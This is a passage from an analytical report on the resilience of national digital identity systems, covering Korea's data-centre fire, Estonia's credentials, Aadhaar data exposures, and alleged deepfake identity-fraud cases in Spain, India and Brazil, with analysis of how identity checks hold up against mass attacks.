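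The country's audit board published its findings in September 2026. 김 (2026), in *감사원 “국정자원 화재는 총체적 인재… 무등록 업체 불법 시공”*, reports that the contractors had illegally subcontracted the battery move to two unregistered firms, whose workers cut the power to only one of eight battery racks. Managers asked firefighters not to spray water for fear of damaging the computers, and no one did for three hours. In May 2024 the centre had turned away a fire inspection, saying the computer rooms were a security area.

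The board also found that 237 of the 709 systems kept their original data and their backup in the same room, where a single fire could destroy both. Operators managed to use disaster recovery for only seven of the 54 systems that had some form of it. The board put the damage at 351.1 billion won, about $260 million, mostly from lost files and lost time.

The government has since changed how it decides which systems to restore first. It used to grade systems largely by number of users, so some that mattered a great deal to a few people had low grades and were restored late. *국정자원 화재 재발 막는다…공공 정보시스템 등급 전면 개편* (한, 2026) describes a new grading of all 15,033 public systems by their effect on people's lives. The top grade has 73 systems, including resident registration.

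Each top-grade system must have a duplicate running in a distant data centre, with a target of recovering within one hour. *국정자원 화재 1년…정부, 1만5천개 시스템 안정성 강화한다* (한, 2026) reports that the government planned to start building disaster recovery for resident registration and 12 other important systems in October 2026 and finish by mid-2027. The government intends to close the Daejeon centre by 2030.

The order of priorities is right, but the register will have waited up to 21 months for this protection. SCMP's *South Korea faces digital firestorm after data centre blaze* reported that President Lee Jae-myung called it surprising that there was no better backup after similar outages in 2023. Cost is one likely reason for the delay. Parliament approved about 392 billion won, more than the audit board's estimate of the damage, for the first year of repairs, the new recovery systems and the gradual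 move out of Daejeon. The new rules also require recovery drills, which may matter as much as the money, given that 47 of the 54 existing recovery systems went unused.

### What Estonia's three credentials share

Estonia has gone further than most countries in giving people a second way to log in. In April 2026 it had 1,274,845 ID cards, about 222,000 Mobile-ID users and 785,000 Smart-ID users, according to ID.ee.

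Even so, many people have no backup credential. If no one used both phone-based credentials, the two would cover about 1,007,000 people. Assuming one card per person, that would leave at least 268,000 cardholders with neither. Many Estonians probably do use both, so the real number is likely higher.

For those who have all three, the protection depends on what fails:

| What fails | ID card issued before November 2025 | ID card issued since | Mobile-ID | Smart-ID |
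|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in one maker's card chip | Fails if it has that chip | Fails if it has that chip | Works | Works |
| SK ID Solutions' status service | Fails | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Zetes's status service | Works | Fails | Works | Works |
| The owner's phone | Works with a card reader | Works with a card reader | Fails | Fails |
| A wrong entry in the population register | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

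The first row is the 2017 crisis, which the three credentials handle well. The second row is the weak point, though it will matter less as the older cards expire. Losing a phone is the most ordinary problem. It takes away Mobile-ID and Smart-ID together, and fewer people may keep a card reader at home now that they can also sign by holding an ID card against a phone.

In the last row no backup helps. Only someone with the power to correct the register can repair a wrong entry.

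Spare credentials also let an attacker choose which one to target. The ID card, Mobile-ID and Smart-ID have the same legal status, but Parsovs considers the card far superior in several respects. Harrik reported in 2021 that, according to Parsovs, phishing attacks on Mobile-ID and Smart-ID users were taking money from dozens of people every month. A careful ID card owner who adds a phone app gains protection against being locked out but takes on the app's risks. According to ID.ee, a more secure version of Smart-ID, called Smart-ID+, became available in February 2026 for logging in to state services.

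Cybernetica's case study recommended that Estonia depend less on any single identity platform, and the spread of Smart-ID has achieved much of this. The remaining step is to have credentials that differ in both provider and hardware. A service could then require the stronger credential for high-stakes requests, such as a loan or a change of address, and accept any of them for viewing a library record.

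### Getting back in without the credential

Every recovery route has to accept some other proof of identity from people who have lost a card, a phone or a PIN. An Estonian who has forgotten both the PIN and the PUK code that unblocks it can order a new envelope of codes from the police board. One who has lost the card goes to an office, where an official compares their face with a photograph. The Korean bank tellers used a phone line as their fallback.

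People replacing a lost or compromised credential have to prove their identity some other way, and that proof is often weaker than the credential itself. Checking it is hardest in a crisis, when offices are crowded and staff are in a hurry. Cutting the check at a police desk from ten minutes to five would double the number of cards the desk can replace, but halve the time an official has to spot an impostor. A stricter check would keep out more impostors, but also some people who have just lost all their documents in a house fire.

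An impostor can therefore get a genuine credential in Leena's name without breaking her key or stealing her card. He can report the card lost, apply for a replacement, and collect it at the office, while her own card stops working.

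## Aadhaar data exposures and what they put at risk

An impostor who wants a new card in Leena's name has to know enough about her to get past the official at the desk, and her identity number, address and date of birth would help. In India, details like these have leaked repeatedly since 2017, mostly through offices and companies that had legitimate access to them.

### One central store and many copies

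The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) keeps the Aadhaar register in one database, the Central Identities Data Repository. According to the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India* (2021), the database holds each resident's ten fingerprints, scans of both irises, photograph, name, date of birth, gender and address, and sometimes a phone number and email address. Before issuing a number, UIDAI compares the applicant's fingerprints and irises with everyone else's to check that the person has not already enrolled. The number has 12 random digits and lasts for life.

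UIDAI had issued 1.29 billion Aadhaar numbers by March 2021. Organisations now use the Aadhaar database to authenticate people about 100 million times a day, and UIDAI is preparing for up to 300 million, according to IANS's *UIDAI prepares Aadhaar infrastructure for 300 million daily authentications* (2026).

In March 2021, only 164 organisations had their own access to query the Aadhaar database, through 22 intermediaries, but such organisations can let other bodies use that access. Another 177 registrars and 436 enrolment agencies collected people's data for the register. There is no public count of the welfare offices, employers and hotels that keep Aadhaar numbers or photocopies of the cards, but there must be many thousands.

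The Aadhaar database can answer a query with only a yes or no, or it can return the person's details through a service called e-KYC (for "know your customer"). This saves a bank from typing in the details but leaves another copy of them outside the database. By March 2021, UIDAI had handled more than 9 billion e-KYC requests, about seven for every Aadhaar number issued.

*Aadhaar's Success Story Deserves a Closer Look* (Banerjee, 2026) traces many of Aadhaar's problems to the decision to give each person one biometric identifier for life and use it for bank, phone, tax and welfare records. Anyone who obtains two leaked lists can therefore match them by Aadhaar number.

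### Exposure and compromise

Exposure of a person's information, such as their number or address, becomes compromise when someone can pass a check as that person. In Estonia, knowing a person's number doesn't help someone log in as them, because a login requires the card and its PIN. In India, whether exposed information is enough to impersonate someone depends on which check a service uses.

| How the service checks | What the person must supply | Are leaked details enough? |
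|---|---|---|
| A clerk looks at a card or photocopy | A convincing document | Often, if the impostor can forge the document |
| Demographic match | Number, name and other details | Yes |
| One-time code | Number and a code sent to the registered phone or email | No |
| Fingerprint or iris | A live scan | No |
| Face | A live face | No, unless the impostor can fake one |

A demographic match confirms only that the details belong together, so a careful service would not treat it as proof of who is at the counter. But the stronger checks often fail for genuine people. UIDAI told the auditors that 74 to 76 percent of fingerprint transactions succeeded in 2019–20, though a second attempt may work. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that nobody who deserves a welfare benefit should lose it because authentication failed, so offices have to accept other proof. This protects people with worn fingerprints,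 but it lets an impostor with convincing documents avoid the scanner.

### Numbers on government websites, 2017

On 1 May 2017 the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, published *Information Security Practices of Aadhaar (or lack thereof)* (Sinha and Kodali, 2017), a study of four government portals. It found that anyone could read the Aadhaar numbers of people who received pensions, rural employment wages or a state insurance benefit. Many entries also included bank account numbers, and some included caste, religion, address and photographs. From the portals' own published totals, the researchers estimated that 130 to 135 million Aadhaar numbers and about 100 million bank account numbers had been publicly visible. They downloaded only enough records to demonstrate the problem, so nobody has counted them all.

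The departments had put the lists online themselves to make welfare spending transparent, and search engines had indexed them. Some portals hid part of each number, but not always the same digits, so someone with several lists might have reconstructed the whole number. Two weeks later, Sinha and Kodali changed "leak" to "public disclosure" in an updated version because the press had wrongly reported a break-in at the central database. They added that the wording makes no difference to someone defrauded because of the exposure.

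The departments had removed or masked the data before the study came out, which effectively confirms that it had been online. The central government had cautioned the states on 25 April, so it already knew of the problem, according to Scroll's *Around 13 crore Aadhaar numbers easily available on government portals, says report*. Global Voices (2017) described further cases, including a site with the Aadhaar numbers of at least 500,000 children.

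### A login for 500 rupees, 2018

In January 2018 Rachna Khaira, a reporter for the Indian newspaper The Tribune, paid an anonymous seller 500 rupees, less than $10, for a login that let her enter any Aadhaar number and see the holder's name, address, photograph, phone number and email address. She traced the trade to village service centres, whose operators had enrolled people for Aadhaar until the government took the work away. The newspaper suspected that more than 100,000 operators had bought access, but nobody has confirmed that figure.

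A senior UIDAI official in Chandigarh told Khaira that only he and his superior should have had such a login in Punjab, and called the access a "major national security breach". UIDAI's headquarters called the story misreporting in its press note of 4 January (UIDAI, 2018), but said that someone appeared to have misused a search facility meant for officials who handle complaints. UIDAI thereby conceded the main point, that an outsider had looked at people's records. The Tribune made the same argument in *UIDAI says Tribune story misreporting read how that is wrong*.

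On 7 January UIDAI (2018) confirmed that it had filed a criminal complaint naming Khaira and her newspaper as well as the sellers. It said the law required it to name everyone involved and that this did not make them guilty. That may be correct, but the complaint would still discourage other reporters from testing the system.

The headline was right that the login gave access to a billion people's details, but wrong about what buyers obtained, because the login showed one record at a time, and only to someone who already had the Aadhaar number. But more than 130 million numbers had been on public websites a year earlier. UIDAI said it kept a complete log of searches, so it could have counted the improper ones, but neither press note gives a figure.

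Two months later a security researcher found a similar flaw at Indane, a state-owned utility company. According to Privacy International's *Aadhaar Security Fail*, Indane had left its connection to Aadhaar data unprotected, so anyone could look up any number.

### Altered enrolment software, 2018

In September 2018 HuffPost India reported that people were selling an altered version of the Aadhaar enrolment software for as little as 2,500 rupees. Firstpost's *UIDAI dismisses reports about the alleged hack of Aadhaar enrolment software* (2018) explains that the alteration disabled checks on who is enrolling people and where. Unlike the exposures, this affects what goes into the register, and Privacy International's *Widely-available software patch enables the creation of new people* warns that the register could contain many false entries as a result.

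UIDAI replied that false entries were impossible. Its central system authenticates the operator and compares each applicant's fingerprints and irises with everyone else's before it issues a number. UIDAI had also blacklisted more than 50,000 operators for breaking its rules. The central comparison should catch someone who enrols twice under two names, but it can't tell whether a first-time applicant has given the right name, which depends on the operator and the documents. HuffPost's report did not establish how many false entries, if any, came from the altered software, so the evidence doesn't show that false entries were impossible or that there were many.

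Saini (2018), in *'What Security Breach?'*, complained that UIDAI answers every such report with a standard denial and never publicly admits that anything needs fixing. But UIDAI does sometimes make fixes. It announced the virtual ID, its main safeguard for Aadhaar numbers, within days of The Tribune's story.

### An offer of 815 million records, 2023

On 9 October 2023 an anonymous seller on a criminal forum offered to sell 815 million records containing Indians' Aadhaar and passport details, according to Resecurity's *PII belonging to Indian citizens including their Aadhaar IDs offered for sale*. Press reports linked the data to the Indian Council of Medical Research, a government body, but Business Today's *81.5 crore Indians' personal data leaked, claims hacker* (2023) reported that the exact source was still unknown.

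The government confirmed part of this. In *Personal Data of Aadhar Registered Users* (2023), the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told parliament that the national cyber response team had received samples "claiming to be" from the council and had notified the council. Officials found the seller had posted the details of about 100,000 people. They checked 50 of these records, and all of them matched, according to Scroll's *Delhi Police arrests four for ICMR data leak*. Police arrested four men that December.

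If the officials picked those 50 at random, then very probably at least 94 percent of the posted sample was genuine. But the seller chose the sample, which was about 0.01 percent of what they claimed to have. The evidence supports a leak of roughly 100,000 real people's details, while the seller's figure of 815 million is unverified.

Data leaked from CoWIN, India's vaccination register, in June 2023. The health ministry first denied that the public site was at fault, and police later arrested a man in connection with the case. The leak shows how data can move between public bodies. According to South First's *From denial to action mode*, the ministry said it had given outside organisations, including the medical research council, their own connections for sharing data.

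### "No breach of the central store"

In December 2018 a member of parliament asked how often Aadhaar data had leaked, and whether anyone had investigated the agencies responsible. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Incidents of Breach of Aadhaar Data* (2018) stated that nothing had leaked from the central repository, so the question of investigations did not arise. In December 2023 a minister repeated that nothing had leaked from the repository, but acknowledged 165 breaches of Indian citizens' data since January 2018.

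The assurance may well be true for fingerprints and irises. No one has published evidence of a break-in, and even Sinha and Kodali, who were severe critics, agreed that there had not been one. But there is little independent confirmation, because government auditors asked UIDAI for its information security files and did not get them.

UIDAI said the search facility that Khaira used gave no access to biometric details. That was wrong under India's Aadhaar Act, because she could see photographs, which the Act counts as "biometric information". The Act reserves the term "core biometric information" for fingerprints, irises and similar features.

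Exposed Aadhaar details can cause harm even without a fingerprint or iris scan, although UIDAI claimed in January 2018 that nobody could misuse them without one. Its own regulations already allowed authentication by one-time code or demographic match, and many offices only look at the card. Khaira reported that police had arrested a man a month earlier for withdrawing money from someone else's bank account with a fake Aadhaar card. Some of the harm involves no fraud. Privacy International reports that fear of exposure has led some people with HIV to avoid treatment.

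The government is right, though, that a breach of the central store would be far worse than anything that has happened so far. More than a billion people would lose control of fingerprints they cannot replace.

### The audit of data and duplicates

The auditors also found errors in the register. UIDAI had cancelled about 475,000 duplicate numbers by November 2019, roughly one in 2,600 of those issued. Some residents had received two numbers, and the Bengaluru regional office had recorded cases in which different people's numbers were linked to the same biometric data. UIDAI could not supply figures for its other regional offices.

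UIDAI put the accuracy of its biometric comparison at 99.9 percent. If that means it catches 999 of every 1,000 attempts to enrol twice, then 475,000 missed duplicates imply 475 million attempts, which is hard to believe. Either the comparison is less accurate in practice or many of the duplicates never went through it. At least some plausibly did not, because UIDAI had issued about 115 million numbers to children under five without taking fingerprints or iris scans, and the auditors thought that some children whose numbers had lapsed might have enrolled again.

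UIDAI's rules also require every connected organisation to have its systems audited each year. In 2015–16, only two of the 223 organisations that query the store did so. In 2018–19, certified auditors examined 106 of 204 and UIDAI examined eight itself, so at least 90 went unchecked. UIDAI pointed out that compliance was rising and agreed to audit every organisation within a three-year cycle.

The auditors' most serious concern was that fingerprints might have been kept outside the central store. Until April 2018, organisations could use scanners that did not encrypt a fingerprint before passing it to other software, and some of that software may have been able to keep a copy. UIDAI had ordered organisations to check their software and report by March 2017, but none met the deadline. In the following year, UIDAI handled nearly 3.85 billion e-KYC requests. There is no evidence that anyone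 stored fingerprints on a large scale, but UIDAI had no way to rule it out. A stored fingerprint would be a compromise as well as an exposure, even if the central store was never breached.

### Virtual IDs, vaults and a new app

Since April 2018, UIDAI has accepted fingerprints only from registered scanners, which encrypt them inside the device. Residents can also lock their biometrics, so that a copied fingerprint can't be used for authentication until they unlock them. The lock is especially useful to people who rarely use a scanner, but someone who collects food rations with a fingerprint every month may find it too much trouble.

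Other measures limit the spread of the Aadhaar number. A virtual ID is a temporary 16-digit number that a resident can give instead and cancel later. UIDAI also began giving many organisations a token in place of the Aadhaar number. Each organisation receives a different token for the same person, so they can't match their records by comparing tokens. Since 2017, organisations allowed to store the real number have had to keep it in a separate secure system called a "data vault". But the auditors found that UIDAI relied on the organisations' own audit reports to know whether the vaults existed and had not specified how strong their encryption should be.

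These measures do not protect the photocopies of Aadhaar cards that hotels keep. In May 2022 a UIDAI office advised people not to hand out photocopies of their cards, but the government withdrew the advice two days later, saying that people might misinterpret it. In December 2025 UIDAI's chief executive announced a planned rule to stop hotels and event organisers from keeping copies. They would instead register with UIDAI and check people digitally. In January 2026 UIDAI fully launched a new Aadhaar app that lets residents choose which details to share and show a code for the other party to scan.

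These are good changes, but they mainly affect future transactions. A virtual ID can't undo the exposure of a number that was on a public website in 2017, and the number lasts for life. The app also depends on residents having a smartphone and on clerks accepting what it shows.

### When a photograph can move

A stolen photograph used to be useful mainly for printing on a fake card. An impostor can now use AI to turn one picture into a moving face and try to pass an online check with it. Aadhaar has also introduced face authentication, which UIDAI was still testing in 2020. Yet the Act's strictest protection still covers only core biometrics, which exclude photographs, and the auditors noted that connected organisations may store a person's photograph alongside the number.

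Leaked register photographs add to the many faces already on social media because they include people who have never posted a picture. They also come with a name, number, address and often a phone number, so a fraudster doesn't have to work out whose face is whose. This matters far more to someone targeting 10,000 people than to someone targeting one. The other details also help with impersonation, because a caller who knows a pensioner's bank and address is more convincing when he claims to work for that bank.

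Estonia had a comparable leak in July 2021, when a hacker in Tallinn downloaded more than 280,000 identity document photographs from a state database, ERR News reported. He already had the matching names and identity codes. Officials said nobody could log in to state services with a name, code and photograph, which was true because Estonian logins rely on a cryptographic key. The same data would be more dangerous in India, where a face can serve as the credential. It could also put Estonians at risk at any company that opens accounts online by comparing a customer's face with the photograph on a document.

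## Where faked faces and documents get in

An AI-made face helps an impostor only where a system checks faces. Estonians who log in with a card and PIN don't show their faces. Digital India's *Aadhaar Face Authentication Doubles from 100 Crore to 200 Crore Transactions* reports that Aadhaar, India's identity system, had handled two billion face checks by August 2025, up from one billion in January. The harm a fake can do depends on where a system checks faces or documents and on what a person gets by passing.

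### Impersonation, invention and theft

Synthetic impersonation means posing as a real person with AI-generated images, video, voice or documents. The impostor wants something that belongs to that person, such as a pension or a good credit record. A synthetic identity is a person who does not exist, usually put together from invented details and parts of real people's records.

Many writers blur the difference between impersonating a real person and creating a synthetic identity. Awudu, Hooper and colleagues (2025) largely discuss them as one threat in *Generative AI and the Rise of Credential Fraud in Digital Public Infrastructure*. The OECD's *AI Deepfakes Used to Bypass Facial Authentication and Commit Financial Fraud*, a summary of a warning from the Indian authorities, describes criminals who collect faces on video calls as creating synthetic identities, although each face belongs to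 a real person.

A national register protects well against invented people but poorly against impersonation. A bank can check the register to see whether a customer exists. If a man already enrolled in Aadhaar under his own name tries to enrol again under an invented one, the comparison with existing entries should catch him. But if he poses as Leena at a bank, the bank's check will confirm that Leena exists and that the address he gives is hers.

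A thief who has stolen someone's digital key doesn't need a fake face or document. *Desarticulado en Huelva un entramado criminal acusado de defraudar 150.000 euros* (Montes, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Spanish police arrested three people in the province of Huelva, whom they accuse of using digital certificates stolen from more than 70 victims to obtain €150,000 in unemployment benefits. If the police are right, the benefits office received valid signatures made with genuine keys, so revoking the certificates in time would have stopped the claims, but a better face check would not have.

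Fakes can reach a camera check in two ways. In a presentation attack, the impostor shows a false face, print or document to a genuine sensor. In an injection attack, the impostor feeds false images into the checking system in place of the camera's own.

The risk of a faked face getting through depends heavily on who owns the camera. At a police desk, the state owns it and an official sees the applicant in person. In an online check, the applicant owns it and can tamper with everything between the lens and the network. A liveness check that analyses the image may detect a mask, but an injected video bypasses the camera, so the service also needs some assurance that the images came from a real one.

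### Enrolment, changes and everyday logins

An impostor can try to enter an identity system by three doors.

| Door | What the check should establish | What a successful impostor gets | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | Who this person is | A genuine credential in the victim's name | When someone discovers it and revokes it |
| A change of details or a replacement credential | That the applicant is the person already on record | Control of the phone number, address or card that services will rely on from then on | When the victim notices and reverses it |
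| Everyday authentication | That the person present is the one enrolled | One login | When the session closes, unless the impostor uses it to change details |

Leena's chip card protects the third entry point, login, very well. Logging in requires the card and her PIN but no camera, so even a perfect video of her face would not help anyone log in as her.

Officials rely on comparing faces when they issue or replace her card. An impostor who passes this check leaves with a working card and its PINs, and no later login will show that the wrong person has it.

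An impostor at a counter needs a forged document, a resemblance to the victim, or a photograph on file that resembles both of them, because a faked video is little use in person. Awudu and colleagues count face morphs, which are photographs that blend two people's faces, among the threats to identity systems. Morphs are mainly a danger where applicants bring their own pictures. An office that takes the photograph itself, as Leena's did, removes most of the opportunity.

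Remote issuance lacks this protection. If applicants can get a card or certificate through a video call, it is only as secure as that call, even if faked faces can't defeat it in daily use. Police in Spain say a man in Murcia tried to exploit this weakness.

### Spain: a company that issues certificates

In August 2026 Spain's national police announced the arrest of a man they accuse of making 38 attempts to obtain digital certificates in the names of 30 people. SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) reports that he targeted a security company authorised to issue certificates, which people can use across the EU to make legally recognised electronic signatures. OECD's *AI Deepfake Used for Identity Fraud Uncovered After System Malfunction in Murcia* (2026) puts the number of identities at more than 30.

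The company's staff identified applicants on live video calls by comparing the face on screen with the photograph on an identity document. Police say the suspect presented forged documents and altered his face with software. The software failed for about a second during one call and staff saw his real face, according to the security news site SecurityLab. Europa Press' *Detenido al fallar la máscara facial de IA* (2026) also led with this failure.

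Police have not said how many of the 38 attempts produced a certificate, the figure that would show how well the company's check worked. He made the 38 attempts with about 30 names, so he must have tried some names more than once, which suggests the company turned him away at least some of the time. But he was reportedly discovered because of a fault in his software, and staff can't count on the next applicant's software having the same fault.

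If one attempt in Leena's name had succeeded, a bank somewhere in Europe would have accepted a loan contract signed with a certificate from a company she had never dealt with. Her national identity card, however good, would have kept working, so nothing would have alerted her. Every additional issuer gives impostors another place to request a certificate in someone else's name. The state could reduce this risk by notifying people through the register whenever any provider issues a certificate in their name.

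Investigators also found 24 devices with more than 320 phone lines, many registered under stolen identities. Most of the lines came from shops in Murcia, according to SecurityLab. If so, phone shops were a far easier target than the certificate company.

Forged identity documents can make people fraud suspects even if they never lose any money. In December 2026 police in Melilla, a Spanish city on the North African coast, cleared a woman whom three courts had been investigating for fraud. Police had found that someone had used AI to forge her identity card, as Europa Press' *Exculpada una melillense investigada por estafas en tres juzgados* (2026) reported.

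### India: the linked phone number

Anyone who changes the phone number linked to an Aadhaar record receives the one-time codes that many services rely on.

On 28 April 2026 police in Ahmedabad, in western India, arrested four people whom they accuse of doing this to a local businessman. He noticed that he had received no messages for two days, and police found that someone had changed the phone number on his Aadhaar record. According to Lokmat Times' *Ahmedabad Cyber Police arrest four accused of Aadhaar-based fraud of Rs 25,000*, the deputy commissioner in charge said the fraudsters opened his DigiLocker, the government's online document store, made a video from his photograph to pass a biometric check, opened a bank account and borrowed 25,000 rupees, less than $300. DeshGujarat's *AI Deepfake Aadhaar Scam Exposed in Ahmedabad; Four Accused Nabbed* (2026) names four banks where the fraudsters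 gained access to accounts.

In May police arrested three more people, from Uttar Pradesh and Assam. NDTV reports that police describe one as a broker who sold Aadhaar numbers and photographs, one as the technician who made the faked videos, and one as the man whose bank accounts received the loan money. The broker's alleged trade shows how useful the Aadhaar data exposed earlier is to someone who can animate a photograph.

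Police say the accused changed the numbers with Aadhaar update kits at service centres, which handle government paperwork for the public. Gujarat Samachar's *Ahmedabad cyber police bust deepfake-enabled Aadhaar fraud racket, four arrested* (2026) reported that operators of such centres were among the accused but also called the kits unauthorised, so it is unclear whether the operators misused kits they were entitled to have or got them some other way. In 2018 The Tribune traced the sale of Aadhaar logins to the same kind of centre.

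This makes it hard to judge how much the faked video mattered. If a complicit operator was running the kit, the video had to fool only the software, whereas an honest clerk would have seen somebody holding a video up to the camera. Better liveness checks would have made the fraud harder. Counting how many phone numbers each kit changes in a week would have done so too, and would expose a dishonest operator whatever method he used.

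UIDAI knew about the danger before the arrests. In autumn 2025 it had invited proposals for detecting faked faces in near real time, with applications open until 15 November (Digital India, *UIDAI Seeks Real-Time or Near Real-Time Attack Detection Solutions to Defeat Deepfakes*). It was also making phone numbers easier to change. Residents register for its new app by choosing a SIM card and passing a face check, and can use the app to update their mobile number and address (UIDAI, 2026). By February 2026 a million people had used it to update their number.

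Someone who has lost a phone cannot receive a code on it, so there has to be a way to change the number without the old one, and people always have their face with them. A waiting period would make changing the number by face scan safer. The Ahmedabad businessman became suspicious within two days, so he would probably have stopped the change if UIDAI had sent a warning to his old number and waited three days before making it. Honest people with lost phones would go three days without codes, but a state could shorten the wait for anyone who gives a fingerprint in person.

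### Brazil: the login itself

Brazil's gov.br account is a single login for the federal government's online services, and users can open it with a face check on their phone. On 13 May 2025 the Federal Police launched Operation Face Off against a group accused of getting into other people's accounts by imitating their faces. Officers had five temporary arrest warrants and 16 search warrants, according to the consultancy Brownpipe.

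Souza Júnior (2025) reports in *O novo estágio da criminalidade cibernética no Brasil*, a newspaper commentary on the operation, that the group gained access to about 3,000 accounts. He says it claimed dead people's leftover money through the central bank and took out loans in living people's names through Meu INSS, the social security app. Jornal Empresas e Negócios (2025) adds that the loans were repaid through deductions from benefits, so a victim might find out only when a pension payment came in short.

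A check against the register of deaths could stop claims on behalf of the dead, as could better detection of faked faces. No login as a dead person is genuine, so the check would have blocked all those logins without examining any images, as long as the register was up to date.

Living people are harder to protect. Souza Júnior advises users to turn on two-factor authentication, which gov.br offers, and to check their login history. This is good advice, but many social security recipients are elderly, and the people who most need these settings may be the least likely to find them. Making the second factor compulsory for loans would protect them without relying on them to turn it on.

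### How much of this is proven

Almost everything public about these cases comes from police announcements and from articles published within weeks of the arrests, before any trial, and none of it is a court finding.

| Case | What police or commentators allege | What has independent support | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, August 2026 | 38 attempts in about 30 names | Company staff saw the face change during a call | How many certificates he obtained |
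| India, April and May 2026 | Seven people changed phone numbers with faked videos and took loans | A named victim complained that his number had changed | How many other victims there were, and whether the videos were essential |
| Brazil, May 2025 | About 3,000 accounts entered | Judges issued warrants | How many account holders lost money, and how much |

A warrant shows only that a judge found grounds to investigate, which is well short of proof. The staff's observation in Spain is the strongest evidence that a faked face was used. The Indian evidence is good on the changed number but weaker on the method. *Incident 1472* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, describes even the use of AI-generated video as alleged.

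The cases are also a biased sample, because police make arrests when someone notices a fraud, such as a victim whose messages stop or an employee who sees a mask slip. An impostor with a better mask and a less attentive victim would not appear in any of these reports.

### One proof behind several checks

In each of the alleged frauds in Spain, India and Brazil, getting past one check also got the impostors past many others, so they did not have to fool the tax office, the bank and the pension office separately. That check was the certificate issuer's in Spain, the linked phone number in India, and the gov.br login in Brazil.

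The Indian case shows how easily a service can overestimate its own protection. A bank that received the right one-time code and genuine documents from DigiLocker seemed to have two independent reasons to believe it was dealing with the businessman, but both followed from the changed phone number. The bank could not have seen this common-cause failure from its side.

Suppose a bank asks for a code, a document from the online store and a matching set of personal details, and suppose an impostor has a 1 in 50 chance of getting each. If the checks are independent, the chance of passing all three is

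1/50 × 1/50 × 1/50 = 1/125,000.

If whoever controls the phone number can pass all three checks, the chance is 1 in 50, which is 2,500 times higher. Adding a fourth check that the phone number is also enough to pass would not help.

A bank can regain some of the lost protection by asking for something the phone number does not control, such as a signature from a chip card. It could also check when the number last changed. A person who changed phones yesterday and wants a loan today may be honest, but the bank could reasonably wait a few days before paying out.

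### When the genuine holder lets the impostor in

A fraudster can avoid all three entry points by posing as Leena's bank or the police and talking her into approving a login or payment that he has started. Her credential, PIN and face are all genuine, so neither a liveness check nor a certificate check can find anything wrong.

In 2021, Parsovs described monthly phishing thefts from Estonian Mobile-ID and Smart-ID users. He told Harrik that there were few high-profile cases of ID card abuse, and guessed that criminals after money had taken the easiest route. Much of this may be due to how people use the credentials. A user can approve a phone login that was started in a browser on a stranger's computer, but an ID card has to be at the device where the login is happening.

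The same kind of deception works without any identity system. Telangana Today reports a case from the Mumbai region in which callers posed as anti-terrorism officers and kept a man on video calls under what they called "digital arrest". They sent him a forged arrest warrant and a letter that appeared to come from the central bank. He transferred about 15.5 million rupees, more than $150,000. Police arrested a man in July 2026 and found 347 empty SIM card packets. It is not clear that the callers used AI, and the fraud could have worked without it.

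Banks nevertheless expect AI to make such calls more convincing. Banco de España's *Deepfakes y fraudes basados en inteligencia artificial* (2026), a set of training slides from Spain's central bank, lists voice and video impersonation among the fraudulent uses of AI. UBS's *Deepfakes*, the Swiss bank's advice to customers, warns that faked audio can be easier to make than faked video and harder to spot. Neither document measures how often criminals use cloned voices or how much more money they take as a result.

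A cloned voice helps a fraudster most when the victim knows the real one. If a caller sounds like Leena's son or her manager, she has a reason to drop her guard. She has never heard the officer who claims to be investigating her account, so a fraudster playing that part has no particular voice to imitate. AI instead gives him fluent speech in her language and dialect, and lets him call thousands of people without hiring thousands of callers.

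Filtering calls helps no matter who is speaking. Spain has required phone companies to block fraudulent calls and texts since 7 March 2025. By August 2026 they had blocked more than 300 million calls, well over half a million a day, and 26.6 million messages, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2026). The total does not show how many fraudulent calls still got through, and calls from apparently legitimate lines, like the 320 found in Murcia, are probably among the hardest to filter.

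Some defences against faked faces could make fraud easier. UIDAI says its AI voice system can call residents in the local language to ask whether a suspicious authentication attempt was genuine (Business Today, 2026). If an impostor has already changed the linked phone number, the call may well go to them. Otherwise, residents learn that the identity authority sometimes phones unexpectedly about their account, and a fraudster could begin the same way. It would be safer to send an alert that asks for no reply and have residents check it in the app or by calling a number they already know.

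## How well identity checks hold up against mass impersonation

The police cases can't show how often an identity check works. To measure that, testers have to put known honest people and known impostors through the same check and count the mistakes.

### Matches, fakes and refusals

A face check has two parts, a match against a photograph on record and a liveness check. The match can accept a stranger as Leena (a false match) or fail to recognise Leena herself (a false non-match). The liveness check can accept a fake or mistake a real person for a fake. Software that inspects identity documents can likewise accept a forged card or reject a genuine one.

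A trial of an identity check has to report both the share of attacks the check lets through and the share of honest people it refuses. Either figure alone is nearly useless, since a check that refused everybody would stop every attack.

AI-made faces make identity checks depend less on face matching, their most reliable part, and more on liveness detection, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. Matching should stop an impostor who uses his own face, but it will correctly match a convincing fake video of his victim to her photograph. NIST acknowledges in its 2025 guidelines that comparing faces does not prevent this kind of attack.

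### A million cheap attempts

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a check lets through 0.1% of attacks. An impostor who tries once will almost certainly fail. But if criminals make a million attempts,

1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000

of them succeed.

AI matters here mainly because it makes attempts cheaper. The average cost of a successful impersonation is the cost of one attempt divided by the pass rate. If one attempt in 1,000 passes and each attempt costs $100, because somebody has to make a mask and sit in front of a camera, each success costs $100,000, which is more than most victims' accounts hold. If software cuts the cost of an attempt to 10 cents and the pass rate stays the same, each success costs $100, which is less than the loan the accused in Ahmedabad allegedly took out.

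The operator can tighten the check, but this will also turn away honest people. If ten million of them use it and the stricter setting refuses 1%, it turns away 100,000. Suppose it also halves the number of impostors who get in, from 1,000 to 500. The operator has then refused 200 honest people for every impostor it stopped. Many of those people will get through on a second try, but someone with an old phone or an unusual face may fail every time.

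In a quiet month with 1,000 attacks, the same setting would still refuse 100,000 honest people, so about 99% of refusals would be mistakes. Staff who review refusals would get used to approving people, which would be a problem when a mass attack starts.

The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, but someone who finds a fake that passes will use it again, and its pass rate may stay close to 100% until the operator closes the gap. An average pass rate of 0.1% could mean that one technique in a thousand always works. This would be a common-cause failure, like the shared flaw in Estonia's cards. If a gap admits 1,000 impostors a day and takes a week to close, 7,000 get in, so the speed of repair can matter as much as the average pass rate.

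### The US government's trials

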